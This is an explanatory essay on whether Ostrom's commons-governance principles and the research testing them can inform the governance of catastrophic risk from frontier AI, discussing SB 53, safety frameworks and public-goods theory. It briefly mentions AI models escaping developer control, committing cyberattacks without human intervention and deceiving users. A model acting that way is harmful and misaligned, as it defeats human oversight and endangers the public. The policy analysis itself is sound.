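# Ostrom's commons-governance principles and catastrophic risk from frontier AI

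## Ostrom's eight principles and the case of frontier AI

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist who studied how people manage shared resources. Her best-known work concerns common-pool resources such as fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. She found communities that had governed such resources for generations under rules they made themselves, and identified eight features they had in common, which she called design principles. She shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences. The question here is whether the same features could help govern the risk of catastrophe from the most capable AI systems, whose developers also gain from an activity that endangers other people.

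### Hardin's pasture

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to all. A herder who adds one animal keeps everything it earns, which Hardin put at nearly +1, but shares the damage from overgrazing with all the other herders. Suppose, for illustration, that ten herders share the pasture, and that one more animal earns its owner 1 but does damage worth 2. The owner bears 0.2 of that damage and comes out 0.8 ahead, while the group as a whole is 1 worse off. Every herder has the same incentive, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture fails.

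Hardin worried mainly about human population growth, and he used the pasture to argue that it had no purely technical remedy. For resources such as pastures and national parks, he thought a society could either turn the commons into private property or keep it public and ration entry, for instance by auction or lottery. He saw pollution as the same problem in reverse, since the polluter puts something into the commons instead of taking something out. Nobody can fence the air, so for pollution he called for coercive laws or taxes. He wanted "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected, and his examples were taxes, parking fines and the law against robbing banks.

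That phrase leaves some room for people to coerce one another without a state, but Hardin and his followers made little use of it. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) quotes Hardin from a decade later, when he recognised only private enterprise and socialism as alternatives and held that a crowded world needs a "Leviathan", Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful sovereign. Other writers Ostrom cites recommended "iron governments", or public control of common property as a general rule.

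### Ostrom's reply

Ostrom began by restating the pasture as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. Two herders share a meadow. Each can graze half the number of animals that the meadow can feed, or as many as will sell at a profit. Each earns 10 units if both hold back and 0 if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder therefore does better by overgrazing, whether the other holds back (11 rather than 10) or overgrazes (0 rather than −1), so both overgraze and earn nothing.

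Now add an authority that fines every overgrazer 2 units. Overgrazing brings 9 against a restrained neighbour and −2 against another overgrazer, while restraint still brings 10 and −1. Both herders hold back. This is the textbook case for state control, and it depends on an authority that sees everything at no cost. Ostrom then let the authority make mistakes. Call *p* the chance that it fines a herder who overgrazes and *q* the chance that it wrongly fines one who held back. Restraint pays only if

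10 − 2*q* > 11 − 2*p*, that is, if *p* − *q* > ½,

and the condition is the same when the neighbour overgrazes. An agency that catches 70 per cent of the overgrazers and wrongly fines 30 per cent of the others leaves the herders where they started.

Ostrom's alternative was a contract in which the herders agree how to divide the grazing and pay an arbitrator to enforce the agreement. People who use the same meadow every year know roughly how much grazing it can bear, see what their neighbours do, and have a reason to report a breach. Ostrom did not think this would always work, since herders can misjudge the meadow or stop watching each other. She objected that Hardin's readers had mistaken an assumption of the model for a fact about the world. The model assumes that people cannot change their situation, which is true of the jailed prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma but often not of herders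 and fishers.

### The fishery at Alanya

Ostrom's first worked example is the inshore fishery of Alanya, on the Mediterranean coast of Turkey, which she took from fieldwork by Fikret Berkes. About 100 fishers worked there, many in two- or three-person boats, and half belonged to a local cooperative. In the early 1970s, the fishers competed for the best spots, sometimes violently, which raised everyone's costs and left each crew unsure of its catch.

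Members of the cooperative developed a system through more than a decade of trial and error. Every September they list all licensed fishers, including those outside the cooperative. They also list the usable fishing spots by name, spaced far enough apart that a net at one does not block the fish from the next. The fishers then draw lots for their starting places. From September to January each boat moves one spot east every day. After January the boats move one spot west each day until the season ends in May, so that all of them get an equal chance at the migrating fish. SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* (2025), a case file to which researchers at Arizona State University contributed, reports that the fishers hold the September meeting in a coffeehouse. It also reports that when boats outnumber spots, some crews draw blanks and rest, mend nets or fish with longlines until the rotation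 brings them in. It lists 37 boats for 34 spots in 1983.

The fishers police themselves with almost no effort. A crew whose turn it is at a good spot will be there early in the morning, because such days are few. Anyone who sneaks in from a poor spot will therefore meet the crew whose turn he is taking. The other fishers will side with that crew because they want the same protection on their own good days. Ostrom reports that infractions were few and that the fishers dealt with them easily at the coffeehouse. According to the case file, enforcement was rougher and involved social sanctions, exclusion from later lotteries and sometimes threats of violence.

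Kaivanto (2018), who analysed Alanya along with fisheries in Newfoundland and on the French Mediterranean coast, argues that where some spots yield far more than others, a lottery needs some further feature to be self-enforcing. At Alanya the daily rotation seems to be such a feature, because a crew that draws a bad spot only has to wait for a better one. The state also helps a little. The fishers deposit their signed list with the mayor and the gendarmes and rely on a national law that gives cooperatives authority over "local arrangements", although according to SES Library the contract is not legally binding.

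This case has two limits. The rules settle where a boat may fish but don't cap how much it may catch, so the case shows only that they ended a fight over space. The case file's contributors also had too little data to judge how the fishery fared over time, and could find no later update on it.

### The eight principles

Ostrom derived her principles from older systems for managing mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan, and irrigation works in Spain and the Philippines. Acheson (2011) notes that she also compared these systems with failures, including other fisheries in Turkey and irrigation projects in Sri Lanka. In plain words, her principles are as follows.

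1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. People who limit their own catch need some assurance that outsiders will not take what they leave. Ostrom thought closed boundaries a first step only, because a closed group can still ruin its own fishery.

2. The rules fit the place, and what people take is in proportion to what they put in. Alicante in Spain, which has had a dam since 1594, auctions its water, while neighbouring systems without storage share theirs by turns. In one Philippine federation of nine irrigation societies, the three that supplied 48 per cent of the labour and materials received 55 per cent of the water, and the three that supplied 22 per cent received 20. A different division would have raised the harvest, but the farmers accepted this one as legitimate and kept turning out to maintain the works.

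3. Most of the people whom the rules bind can take part in changing them. They know the resource at first hand and notice when a rule misfires. With experience they also learn which rules they can enforce.

4. The monitors are users themselves, or answer to the users. Where farmers take water in turns, the next farmer waits nearby for the present one to finish, so neither can easily stretch his time. Some communities hire guards and give them a reason to look hard: in the Spanish systems a guard keeps part of each fine, and the farmers can dismiss one who slacks.

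5. Penalties start small and rise with the gravity and repetition of the offence. A light fine reminds an occasional offender that people notice. A heavy one, imposed on somebody in real difficulty, can breed resentment and more disobedience. Banishment remains available for those who persist.

6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Suppose that each household must send one person for one day to clean the canal. Does a child count? Is four hours a day's work? If nobody settles such points, households that send their strongest worker feel cheated, and soon only children and the old turn up.

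7. The state does not contest the users' right to organise. Otherwise anyone who dislikes a local rule can go over the heads of the neighbours to an official who recognises only official rules. Ostrom cites the nationalisation of village forests in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India. Some governments could not employ enough foresters to enforce the new regulations, and forests whose use villagers had restricted became open to all comers.

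8. In larger systems, governance comes in layers. Farmers on a small side canal have different problems from the larger group that depends on the main diversion works, and rules at one level alone leave the other without any. Spanish irrigators organise at three or four levels.

The principles work together through a conditional promise, in which each member agrees to keep the rules, short of a dire emergency, as long as the others do. Ostrom called this "quasi-voluntary compliance", a term she borrowed from Margaret Levi's work on taxation. Most taxpayers pay without being forced, but they do so because they expect others to pay and know that the state can compel those who refuse. Monitoring therefore reassures honest members that others are complying, as well as deterring dishonest ones. This also helps explain why anyone would take the trouble to watch the neighbours when the benefit goes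 to the whole group. Part of the benefit is private, because whoever watches learns whether it is still safe to keep complying.

The amount of cheating such a promise can survive depends on how much harm one cheat can do. Ostrom retells two Japanese cases from Margaret McKean's work. In Yamanaka, during the depression of the 1930s, nearly everybody took wood illegally and knew that nearly everybody else did. The commons survived because people stole only out of need, restrained themselves even then, and expected the bad times to pass. In Shiwa, during a severe drought, one farmer who broke open a dike could do grave damage to the others. The village could not tolerate any breach, so all the adult men, including the regular guards, patrolled the dikes every night and watched each other. Catastrophic risk from AI looks much more like the Shiwa case, because a single breach could do grave harm.

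Ostrom presented the principles as regularities. The particular rules differed so much from place to place that they could not explain why the systems had lasted, so she looked for what the systems shared at a more general level. She called the list "still quite speculative" and declined to say that any principle was strictly necessary; later researchers have tested it on many more cases. Her communities also shared other features. Their populations were stable, and they had no great divisions of wealth, skill or ethnicity. People farmed the same plots year after year and expected their children to inherit them, which made a reputation for honesty worth keeping. Anyone who applies the principles elsewhere has to ask how much these background conditions contributed to the systems' survival.

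### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI consists of general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Few organisations can build them. In late 2026 the main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and several Chinese companies, of which DeepSeek is the best known abroad. Any such list depends on how frontier AI is defined. California's frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting those used in later modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

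A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. For instance, a framework might say that if tests show a model could be of real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company will not release it without certain safeguards. Developers first wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but California now requires them from large frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes it as the first legislation on frontier AI safety in the United States. According to a CalMatters digest, the bill's main requirement is that these developers write, publish and implement a framework. The developer still largely decides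 the content, so the framework is a rule that a company writes for itself, unlike the rules that the fishers of Alanya wrote for one another.

The same law gives a usable definition of catastrophe. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the formal name of SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model would "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to destroying or damaging property worth more than $1 billion. A California Assembly committee analysis (2025) makes clear that the harm must arise from a single incident. The law also specifies kinds of incident, which the Future of Privacy Forum summarises: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a crime or cyberattack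 that a model commits without meaningful human intervention; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

"Catastrophic" here covers harms ranging from fifty casualties, which a single airliner crash can exceed, to mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. People who worry about frontier AI often mean harms much larger than fifty casualties. Scale matters for Ostrom's principles because communities learned to manage their fisheries and canals by making mistakes and correcting them, and nobody can learn from the largest of these harms in that way.

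### A test of fit

Ostrom warned that when a writer uses a model as a metaphor and points out one or two similarities to a real situation, readers assume the rest. She had Hardin's pasture in mind, but her own principles can be misused in the same way. A safety framework resembles a fishing rule, and a meeting of AI companies resembles the September gathering in the coffeehouse, but these similarities are not evidence that the AI arrangements will last.

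A fairer test would be to identify how a principle keeps people cooperating in a commons and what that mechanism presupposes about the resource, the users and the harm. The next step is to check whether frontier AI meets those conditions, or whether something else, such as a law or an outside inspector, could take their place. In the policing at Alanya, the crew with the right to a fishing spot finds the intruder sitting on it. This depends on the breach being in plain view, at a known place on a known day. It also depends on the rightful crew losing a catch that same morning, and on the other fishers being willing to help stop the intruder. To apply the principle to AI, one has to find out who, if anyone, is in that crew's position when a company skips a safety test.

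## How strong the evidence is and how far it reaches

Ostrom called her list speculative in 1990, and other researchers soon compared it with commons she had not studied. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás brought their findings together in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010). All three were at Indiana University, where Ostrom worked, and some of their material came from a library on the commons that her research group kept there. They judged the principles "well supported empirically", though the strength of that judgment depends on what they counted.

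### 91 studies and 77 cases

The team collected 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. Sixty of them explicitly evaluated her principles, and 31 contained relevant evidence without mentioning them. Two coders scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the team used the lower score when they disagreed. A study with only favourable evidence could score 5, and one with evenly balanced evidence scored 3. If the coders interpreted a study's data differently from its author, they used the author's interpretation.

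The average score was 3.73, a little below the 4 that stood for moderate support. The 28 studies that combined findings from several places averaged 4.04, the 46 detailed case studies 3.85 and the eight statistical studies 3.50. Support did not differ significantly between forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. The nine abstract studies, which relied on theory and mentioned cases only in passing, averaged 2.33. Cox and colleagues concluded that much of the criticism was theoretical. This is only partly reassuring, because an objection to what case studies can prove is bound to be theoretical, and adding favourable case studies does not resolve it.

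The team also drew 77 individual cases from the detailed studies. Coders marked a case as a success if its author reported successful long-term management of the environment, and as a failure if the author reported a clear breakdown. They then recorded whether each principle was present or absent. They left an outcome or a principle blank where the author's account of it was unclear.

They split three of the principles into two parts each, which made eleven tests. A case supports a principle if it succeeded with the principle in place or failed without it. Any other case counts against the principle. In the table below, the *p*-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if the principle had no connection with success.

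| Principle, or part of one | Cases for | Cases against | Ratio | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear boundaries around the users | 53 | 10 | 5.3 | < 0.0001 |
| 1B. Clear boundaries around the resource | 29 | 13 | 2.2 | 0.049 |
| 2A. Rules fit local conditions | 25 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 2B. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 20 | 2 | 10.0 | 0.002 |
| 3. Users take part in changing the rules | 36 | 13 | 2.8 | 0.001 |
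| 4A. Monitors are present | 50 | 13 | 3.8 | < 0.0001 |
| 4B. Monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 | 11.7 | < 0.0001 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 25 | 11 | 2.3 | 0.019 |
| 6. Cheap, quick settling of disputes | 32 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.01 |
| 7. The state accepts the right to organise | 35 | 16 | 2.2 | 0.032 |
| 8. Nested layers | 34 | 17 | 2.0 | 0.065 |

Accountable monitors have the best record. Of the 28 cases in which the monitors were users or answered to users, 27 succeeded, compared with two of the ten in which the monitors were neither users nor accountable to them. The mere presence of monitors was a less reliable sign of success, with 32 successes in 42 cases.

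Few authors discussed all eight principles, so each row of the table is based on a different set of cases, from 22 for proportional benefits to 63 for user boundaries and for monitoring. For the same reason, the team tested the principles one at a time, so their figures cannot show which combinations a community needs or whether one principle helps without another.

### The weak result for nested layers

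Nested layers are the only principle in the table whose result is not statistically significant by the conventional threshold (*p* < 0.05). Twenty-seven of the 40 cases with layers succeeded, as did four of the 11 without. The ratio of 2.0 also overstates the support for the principle. Most of the cases had layers and most succeeded, so many would have counted as support by chance. With the same totals and no connection between layers and success, the expected ratio would be about 1.3.

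This does not show that nested layers are useless. Only 11 cases lacked them, so the test had little statistical power, and 0.065 is not far from the 0.032 for state recognition. But Ostrom meant nesting for systems too large for a single group to run, so extending her findings from local commons to the whole planet depends on it more than on the other principles. The next lowest ratios, both 2.2, are for the boundaries of the resource and the attitude of the state, which also concern how a commons fits into its surroundings. The highest ratios are for matters inside the group, such as whom the monitors answer to and whether people get back what they put in.

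Another reason for caution is that eleven tests have a fair chance of producing at least one "significant" result by luck. A simple correction divides the usual threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0045. User boundaries, both parts of the second principle, participation in rule-making and both parts of monitoring still pass. Resource boundaries, graduated sanctions, dispute settlement, state recognition and nested layers do not. The correction is strict, and failing it doesn't refute a principle, but the evidence for some of the eight principles is much firmer than for others.

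Even the successful cases of nesting are small by global standards. Many are irrigation systems, whose layers of organisation follow the branching of the canals. Cox and colleagues also point out that "nesting" can mean either that user groups join together in a larger body of their own or that they share management with a government.

### Objections to the evidence

The 77 cases are not a random sample of the world's commons, but ones that researchers chose to visit and described in detail. Leaving out cases with ambiguous outcomes also makes the contrast between success and failure look sharper than it is. Researchers who look for Ostrom's principles may be too ready to find them, though the review offers a partial answer to this concern. Studies that never mentioned the principles were, if anything, more favourable to them than studies that set out to evaluate them (3.97 against 3.60).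 The difference was not statistically significant, and much of it came from the nine abstract studies.

It can also be hard to say whether a principle is present. In Maharashtra, India, three forest communities all had graduated penalties in their rules, but only one applied them strictly, and it was the only one that managed its forest successfully. In the Tanzanian village of Endabeg, all residents belonged to an assembly that was supposed to make decisions about the grazing land, but the assembly was ineffective. A coder who knows that a commons failed may be more inclined to mark a principle as absent in unclear cases like these. The team had two people code every study but did not do the same for every case.

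More seriously, something else may produce both the rules and the success. Cox and colleagues quote Cleaver's study of water management in Zimbabwe, which found that people preferred to spend time negotiating a consensus rather than imposing penalties. The village that seemed to manage its water best also stood out for its farming, its other joint activities and its cheerful social occasions. Perhaps its people cooperated over water because they were already used to cooperating in other things.

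A comparison of two forests in Nepal shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of one principle. At Jylachitti, the users hired and supervised the guards, and each household helped to pay them. At Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, the users had no say over them, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study. But the municipality at Dhulikhel had also banned people from taking anything from the forest, even the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the damage came from unaccountable guards and how much from a rule that did not fit local customs.

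Cause and effect may also run the other way, as three statistical studies of guards suggest. In the Kumaon Himalaya in India, forests were in better condition where communities hired a guard for more months. Among 48 irrigation systems, people cooperated more where there was a guard. But among 95 community-managed forests in India, those with guards were in worse condition. Agrawal and Chhatre, who did that study, think villagers hire guards when their forest is already in trouble. If so, reverse causation can hide a rule's benefit as well as exaggerate it.

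Experiments help here because an experimenter can change one thing and leave the rest alone. *Governing the Commons for two decades* (Berge and van Laerhoven, 2011), an editorial in the *International Journal of the Commons*, reports that researchers ran commons games with students in the laboratory and later with people who use real commons. The results were broadly the same, but the real users varied more in their behaviour. Researchers have repeatedly found that people cooperate better if they can talk face to face. That makes it more plausible that communication causes cooperation, but a game played in an afternoon cannot reproduce the conditions of a centuries-old institution.

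Other critics accept that the principles describe something real but find them too rigid. They complain most about boundaries. Herders in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, use overlapping zones and negotiate access as they need it, so a fixed list of users and a line on a map would misdescribe their system. Several of these critics say they want looser boundaries than they think Ostrom had in mind, but not open access.

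Berge and van Laerhoven conclude that the principles have basically held up, but stress that successful commons only tend to follow them and that few follow all eight completely. They also think that research on the commons supports the limited conclusion that a local community can manage a commons if its dealings with outside governments and markets are weak or absent. The requirements for success increase as those dealings increase.

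### From local commons to global ones

Ostrom thought that lessons from small commons could help with large ones. In *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, she and Michael McGinnis gave three reasons. Many local and global problems are similar in substance. The underlying logic is also similar at both scales, so similar principles should support cooperation. Finally, a global regime that undermines the conditions for local cooperation is unlikely to last.

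The argument about logic has some force, since Hardin's herder has a reason to add another animal whether ten people share the pasture or ten million. But it explains only the temptation. The rules at Alanya also needed the wronged crew to be present, and the logic of the dilemma doesn't guarantee that.

Paul Stern, a researcher at the US National Research Council, had run into a similar problem in the 1970s. He built a laboratory game in which people chose between driving to work alone and sharing a car while oil supplies ran down. He doubted that the results would hold outside the laboratory. Members of a small group can easily talk things over face to face, unlike the drivers of a whole country.

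Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, later asked what sets Ostrom's cases apart. He found six traits that they tend to share.

1. They are local or regional, typically covering tens to thousands of square kilometres.
2. They have between tens and a few thousand users.
3. The users deplete the resource on purpose, in the sense that they are consciously there to take fish or timber.
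4. The damage stays within the group, so the people with a reason to take more also have a reason to preserve the resource.
5. The users share a culture and institutions.
6. They can learn from experience, because the resource recovers quickly enough for people to remember what went wrong and behaves in much the same way from year to year.

Global commons such as the climate and the oceans differ on all six. Someone who drives to work is not trying to change the climate and sees no connection between the journey and the damage. The people who stand to lose most are seldom those who gain most, and they may live on another continent or not yet be born. Large companies also have far more power than ordinary households, and Stern mentions that parts of the American coal and oil industries helped generate opposition to climate science to block limits on emissions. Learning from experience is also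 hard, because carbon dioxide goes on affecting the climate for at least a thousand years and there is no second planet to compare with this one.

### Which principles transfer, according to Stern

Stern next asked whether each of Ostrom's principles could help protect global resources and limit the risks of technology. He answered "no" for boundaries, "possibly" for rules that fit ecological conditions, and "yes" for the other six. He based the "possibly" on an example from climate policy. Because the effects of carbon dioxide are irreversible on a human time scale, a budget for total emissions over, say, forty years fits the problem better than a target for one future year.

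Several of the principles needed new wording. "Most users" cannot write the rules if the users are all of humanity, and the biggest polluters have little reason to write rules that protect everyone else. Stern therefore asked for meaningful participation by the whole range of "interested and affected parties", including people who suffer the damage without using the resource.

He changed the monitoring principle in a similar way. The large users of a global commons are in the best position to measure what they take, but they have a reason to underreport it. Monitors should therefore be independent of them and answer to everyone affected. This differs considerably from Ostrom's villages, where users could do the monitoring because they were also the victims.

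Stern thought graduated sanctions and low-cost dispute settlement were probably as important globally as locally, but harder to arrange when the parties live under different legal systems or even in different centuries.

On the right to organise and nested layers, he warned that local freedom can backfire if a government or company uses it to push its costs onto others. Higher authorities may then have to restrict local control in some respects while helping in others, for instance with scientific knowledge or money. He also saw some hope in reputation, because even an institution without legal powers can publicise good and bad practice, and this can influence a large company that cares what its customers and investors think.

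Stern also added principles that hardly come up in a village. One is to invest in science, since people can't monitor or punish damage that nobody understands. Another is to combine scientific analysis with broad public discussion, because users facing uncertainty are tempted to act as if the most optimistic forecast were true, and companies with a stake in the answer may control much of the research. He also wanted institutions that plan for their own revision, and a mixture of institutions from the local to the global. His final list of seven principles, as Berge and van Laerhoven reproduce it, has no separate entry for boundaries or dispute settlement, and sanctions appear only as one of the tasks that the mixture of institutions should carry out.

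These judgements are weaker evidence than the results for local commons. Ostrom derived her principles from successes and failures, but Stern acknowledged that global commons offer few successes to learn from. His "yes" therefore means that a principle still makes sense at a larger scale, whether or not anyone can put it into practice there. A later comparison, *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems* (2014), examined the principles in only five large systems (the forests of Indonesia, the Great Barrier Reef, the Rhine, the ozone layer and Atlantic bluefin tuna), whereas Cox and colleagues had 77 cases of community management.

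### Frontier AI on Stern's six traits

Stern treated new technologies as a commons problem when their use puts people other than the users at risk, and he called such risks common-pool hazards. He argued that this view adds self-governing institutions outside the state to the usual options of treaties, national regulation and price incentives.

A technology need not match either of his two types on every trait. David Rozas and colleagues, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons*, applied the six traits to large online projects such as Wikipedia and Firefox. They found that these projects have the conflicting interests and mixed cultures of a global commons. But reading an article does not use it up, so they set aside depletion. They also rejected the idea that such communities cannot learn from experience.

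Frontier AI is a mixture too. In the table below, the descriptions of local and global commons come from Stern, and the last column applies the same traits to the AI industry in late 2026.

| Trait | Local commons | Global commons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic scale | A forest, fishery or watershed | The planet, or very large parts of it | Development in a few countries, possible harm anywhere |
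| Number of actors | Tens to thousands | Millions to billions | A handful of leading developers, with millions of customers |
| Awareness of the damage | People take from the resource on purpose and depend on it for much of their living | Damage is an unintended by-product that most users barely notice | Risk is an unintended by-product, but developers study it and publish policies on it |
| Interests and power | Costs and benefits stay mainly within the group | Much of the cost falls on other places and generations; some users are far more powerful than others | Developers make the main decisions and earn the revenue; a catastrophe could hit people who had no say, as well as the developers |
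| Culture and institutions | Shared | Varied | A common technical field, but competing companies under different governments, chiefly the American and the Chinese |
| Learning from experience | The resource recovers, is fairly stable and can be compared with others | Recovery is slow or impossible, the science is hard and there is only one planet | Small incidents can teach lessons; the largest harms may leave no second chance, and the models keep changing |

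The number of leading frontier AI developers is at or below the low end of the range for local commons, and smaller than the number of boats in Alanya in 1983. Their many customers are more like the households in Stern's account of climate change, who contribute to the problem but do not make the largest decisions. The developers also know far more about the danger than a motorist knows about the effect of one journey. The potential harm, however, is global, as it is with the climate and the oceans.

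In the places Ostrom studied, small groups tended to bear the damage they caused. If irrigators in a small village cheat, for example, their own fields dry out. Studies of such villages can't easily show whether people kept the rules because there were few of them or because they would suffer the consequences themselves. The difference matters for frontier AI, where the participants are few but most of the people at risk are outside the group.

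## What kind of shared problem catastrophic AI risk is

Ostrom drew her principles from common-pool resources, so applying them to AI requires asking whether catastrophic AI risk is such a resource, or at least behaves like one. Economists sort goods into four kinds by their excludability and subtractability. Excludability is how easily somebody can keep others from using a good. Subtractability, also called rivalry, is how much one person's use reduces what is left for everyone else.

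| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves no less for others |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to keep people out | Private good, such as an oil reserve | Club good, such as a satellite network |
| Hard to keep people out | Common-pool resource, such as ocean fish stocks | Public good, such as a stable climate |

The examples come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025). Many goods fall between the extremes, and law or technology can change where they fall. For example, anyone with an aerial can receive a television signal unless the broadcaster scrambles it.

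One activity can also involve several kinds of goods. In an irrigation system, the water one farmer takes is lost to the next, but a repaired canal serves everybody along it. The farmers Ostrom studied had to solve both problems, so her principles cover contributions of labour as well as shares of water. In frontier AI, people describe at least four things as shared problems: safety research, the catastrophe itself, society's tolerance for risk, and the reward for being first. These don't all belong in the same cell of the table.

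### Safety research as a public good

Suppose a laboratory finds a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its users, and publishes the method. Every other developer can then use it without leaving less for anyone else. But the laboratory bore the whole cost of the research and gets only a fraction of the benefit, while its rivals get the method for free. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for others to do the research, and together they do less of it than they would if they could agree to share the cost.

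Blomquist and colleagues make this argument and find related ones in several international statements. The IDAIS-Venice statement of September 2024, from a series of dialogues between AI scientists, treats safety protocols and verification methods as public goods. The Manhattan Declaration of the same month treats scientific knowledge about AI as one. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) uses the argument to support an international research project with its own computing power and access to leading models, because safety "may be underfunded by default". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that even companies that sincerely want to put safety first face shareholder pressure to cut corners.

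*Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023) cites an estimate that roughly 100 researchers worked on AI safety in 2022, compared with more than 100,000 on making AI more capable. The figures are old, and they don't prove that anyone was free-riding, since companies had commercial reasons to hire people who could improve their products.

The term "public good" suits published knowledge but fits other parts of safety work less well. Computing power and experienced researchers are scarce, so a project that uses them leaves fewer for others. Companies can also keep their testing tools secret. Safety and capability overlap too, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Because the developer earns something from this research, it does more of it than the simple theory of public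 goods predicts, but it also has a reason not to publish. Blomquist and colleagues point out that governments may also withhold such methods if they see them as a source of national advantage.

One member of a group may gain so much from a pure public good that it is willing to pay for the good alone. The economist Mancur Olson called such groups "privileged". A company that would gain 120 from research costing 100 will do the research, even if its rivals get the results for free. Blomquist and colleagues think that powerful states might provide some AI safety in this way, although states acting separately could also contribute to a race.

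### The catastrophe as a public bad

An engineered pandemic could reach people wherever they lived, and one person's illness would not make anyone else safer. If a developer's model helped cause it, that developer would have chosen how much risk to take and collected the revenue, while most of the harm fell on other people. Developers therefore tend to take more risk than the people exposed to it would accept. For these reasons, such a catastrophe can be called a public bad.

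An article in the journal Angle makes a similar case about climate change, biotechnology and geo-engineering (deliberate intervention in the climate). It calls reducing such risks a global public good and gives two further reasons why people neglect it. The first is that prevention costs a few organisations a great deal and helps everyone else only a little, so those organisations lobby harder than the people who benefit. The second is that when prevention works, no disaster occurs, so the money spent on it looks wasted.

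Calling safety a public good is equivalent to calling catastrophe a public bad, because safety here means the absence of a catastrophe, which benefits everybody. Research is one means of achieving safety, but it doesn't guarantee it, because a catastrophe could still happen if a developer ignored excellent research.

The label fits the largest harms best. California's definition of catastrophic risk also covers a cyberattack that does a billion dollars of damage, which might hit only a single city. A bank can buy better defences against such an attack than a village hospital can, and that protection is largely a private good. The victims of smaller catastrophes can often be identified and sometimes compensated, but no such remedy exists for the loss of most of humanity.

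It is also less obvious what a rule should limit for frontier AI than for a commons such as a fishery. Fishers deplete a fishery by taking fish, so a community can limit the damage by limiting the catch. A dangerous model results from many decisions about training, testing, security and release, none of which removes a unit from a shared stock.

### A budget of risk, or of trust

In a paper for United Nations University, Hausenloy and Dennis try to treat AI risk as a commons problem, like managing a fishery, and organise their advice to a UN advisory body around Ostrom's eight principles. They define the commons as "society's capacity to benefit from AI without tipping into disaster" and compare it with the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. Their idea can be restated as a risk budget with three premises: society can bear only a limited amount of danger from AI, each developer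 uses up some of that amount and leaves less for the others, and it is hard to stop new developers from drawing on it. If all three premises hold, the capacity is a common-pool resource and somebody should ration it.

The comparison with the atmosphere is weakest on the second premise. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so a tonne emitted decades ago still counts against the limit. But if a developer runs a 1% risk for a year and nothing goes wrong, that risk is over and doesn't reduce how much risk the next developer can take. One exception is when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Other people can keep copies, and the danger from those copies can build up as more models are released.

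The first premise also requires somebody to choose the limit. Physics determines how the atmosphere responds to carbon dioxide, but no fact of nature makes a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 1,000 acceptable and 1 in 500 too high. A government could create something to ration by picking a number and dividing it among developers, but it would also need to estimate how much risk each developer creates, and nobody can yet do that with any precision. A developer could also stay within its share and still cause the catastrophe.

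The lack of a known limit also makes agreement harder. The economist Barrett (2013) found that a treaty can easily keep countries below the threshold for climate catastrophe if they know for certain where it lies and avoiding catastrophe is worth much more than it costs. In an invented example, five countries have emitted 100 units between them, one more unit would earn a country 1, and a catastrophe would cost each country 60. If they all know that one more unit would cause the catastrophe, no country gains by emitting it.

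- If everyone knows that the threshold is exactly 100, the next unit earns its emitter 1 and costs it 60. No country emits it.
- If the threshold could lie anywhere between 50 and 150, the next unit raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. It earns the emitter 1 and costs it 0.6 on average, so the country goes ahead, although the five together lose 3.

AI developers are in the second position at best, since nobody has established even a plausible range for the threshold.

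Public trust is a better candidate for a common-pool resource. Customers, voters and regulators may judge the industry as a whole, so a serious accident at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. A company that skimps on safety keeps the savings but shares the loss of trust with its competitors. Trust can also recover, as a fish stock can, if the companies behave well for long enough.

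Dependence on the same public trust gives developers a reason to watch one another, but it protects the public only indirectly. A danger does not reduce that trust until people learn of it, and companies could preserve trust by keeping incidents quiet. A company with a good reputation may also escape some of the blame for a rival's accident, in which case trust is less of a shared resource than it seemed.

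### The prize for being first

Commercial advantage is the easiest of the four to classify. It is a private good because it is both subtractable and excludable. It is subtractable because only one company can be first with a given capability, and a contract that goes to the leader does not go to a rival. It is excludable because the leader can keep its methods secret and charge for access to its model.

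Much of the research on cooperation over AI has focused on races for this prize, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, which summarizes de Neufville and Baum's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A race could bring useful AI sooner, but it is dangerous if developers neglect safety work to win. The research group AI Impacts (2016) described the same incentive for governments, which may put speed ahead of safety if they expect a rival country to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI.

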